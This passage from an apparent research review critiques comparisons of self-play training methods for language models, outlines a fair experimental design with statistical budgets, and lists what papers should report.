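Even so, the comparison has weaknesses. The original VisPlay uses 512 prompts per step, but Ong and colleagues cut this to 30 because their datasets were smaller. They write that the number of updates per phase matches the original, but elsewhere they give 80 for the original and 20 for their own. The compute figures are also inconsistent, since runs of 12 to 33 hours on three GPUs would take 36 to 99 GPU-hours. RLCE's settings also vary between tests, while VisPlay's main settings stay fixed. For example, RLCE uses one initial evidence check in each direction for intentions and six for humour.

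Readers can find these weaknesses because Ong and colleagues published enough detail to reveal them. Their result is good evidence that RLCE suits these social tasks better than a scaled-down VisPlay, but we can't conclude much from it about self-play in mathematics, where voting is more likely to produce the right answer.

### A fair experiment

A fair test would start with two base models of similar size from different families, such as Qwen and Llama, and train each of them in six ways:

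- adversarial self-play;
- the same system with an untrained proposer;
- a fixed set from a full question-synthesis pipeline;
- puzzles from a generator;
- a curated set;
- the curated questions with random rewards.

Comparing against an untrained proposer would isolate the benefit of adapting the questions. Training with random rewards would show how much a model gains without any information about which answers are right.

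In a fair comparison, every version would use the same optimizer, prompts, answer limits and number of attempts per question. Each could filter its questions by difficulty, but the attempts needed for filtering would count towards its budget. So would the proposer's training, a teacher's answers and any other hidden input. GPU-hours are the better measure of that budget when answer lengths differ, as they did in Liu, Wu and colleagues' puzzle experiments. Each team would also get the same allowance for tuning.

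The number of training runs depends on the size of the difference that matters. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, and each method has $n$ runs, the difference between two averages has a standard error of

$$2\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference between two methods is 2.8 points with one run each, 1.6 with three and 1.0 with eight. A two-point lead, about the size of CasePlay's over fixed questions, would therefore need eight runs per method to be two standard errors above zero. Testing six methods on two models with eight runs each would take 96 training runs. Based on the GPU time Ong and colleagues report for VisPlay, that would be between 2,500 and 4,200 GPU-hours, or four to seven days on 24 GPUs. Longer reasoning or larger models would take much more GPU time.

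A fair comparison would use test problems newer than both base models, and a separate set of problems to choose which checkpoint to report. It would also need more problems than one new AIME provides, since at 50% accuracy, a standard error of two points requires about 625 problems, or roughly 21 exams of AIME's size. Comparing models on the same problems reduces that number. Some of the problems can be generated, as Wu and colleagues' arithmetic problems were, but generated problems cover a narrower range of skills.

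### Equal questions or equal compute?

Even a fair experiment can produce different winners, depending on what the researchers hold equal. Li and colleagues use a curve from earlier research on scaling that makes this easy to see:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

$R_0$ is the starting score, $A$ is the ceiling that training approaches, $C$ is the amount of training and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the amount that gives half the possible gain. $B$ controls how steep the curve is.

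The following numbers are invented. Let $C$ be the number of questions the solver trains on, and set $B$ to 1. Both methods start at 40. Self-play has a ceiling of 60 and gets halfway there after 2,000 questions. A fixed set has a lower ceiling of 55, because its questions don't adapt, but gets halfway after 1,000. The fixed set needs eight rollouts per question. Self-play needs 40, because it must also score and filter its proposals. (By the earlier estimates, Absolute Zero generates about 10 outputs for each question the solver trains on, and R-Zero about 65.)

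| What both methods get | Self-play | Fixed set |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 questions | 53.3 | 52.0 |
| 32,000 rollouts | 45.7 | 52.0 |
| 160,000 rollouts | 53.3 | 54.3 |
| 800,000 rollouts | 58.2 | 54.9 |

Self-play wins when both methods use the same number of questions. With equal rollouts, it loses badly on a small budget and narrowly on a medium one, but wins on a large one. A paper could accurately report any single row and still mislead a developer with a different budget. Researchers should plot scores throughout training, once against the number of questions and once against total compute. These plots would also show whether a method peaks and then declines, as R-Zero does.

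### What papers should report

Li and colleagues' June 2026 primer lists what researchers should disclose so that others can tell where an improvement came from. The list below restates these items in plainer words.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Its source, any labels on individual steps, the conditions under which code or tools ran, and tests of whether checkers can locate errors and withstand small changes |
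| Difficulty | The base model, sampling method, verifier, number of rollouts, temperature, range of success rates and date of the estimate |
| Coverage | The mix of sources, generator, teacher, filtering rule, data split, checks for leaked test problems and risks inherited from earlier models or data |
| Agent tasks | Complete episodes that others can replay, including states, actions, observations, failures, retries, the test for success and the surrounding software |
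| Self-play | What anchors the answers (such as an interpreter or a vote), the rules for selecting and admitting tasks, the verifier, the reuse of old tasks and known failures |
| Training method | The source of the prompts, who wrote the reasoning, the search environment, the source of rewards, the surrounding software and the budget |
| Scaling | The amount of unique data, how often training repeats it, training compute, compute at test time, the search method, updates to the verifier and the evaluation procedure |

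The list would expose many of the problems with existing comparisons, especially uncounted teachers and one-sided filters. But it doesn't explicitly include the number of training runs, the rule for choosing a checkpoint or the effort spent tuning rival methods.
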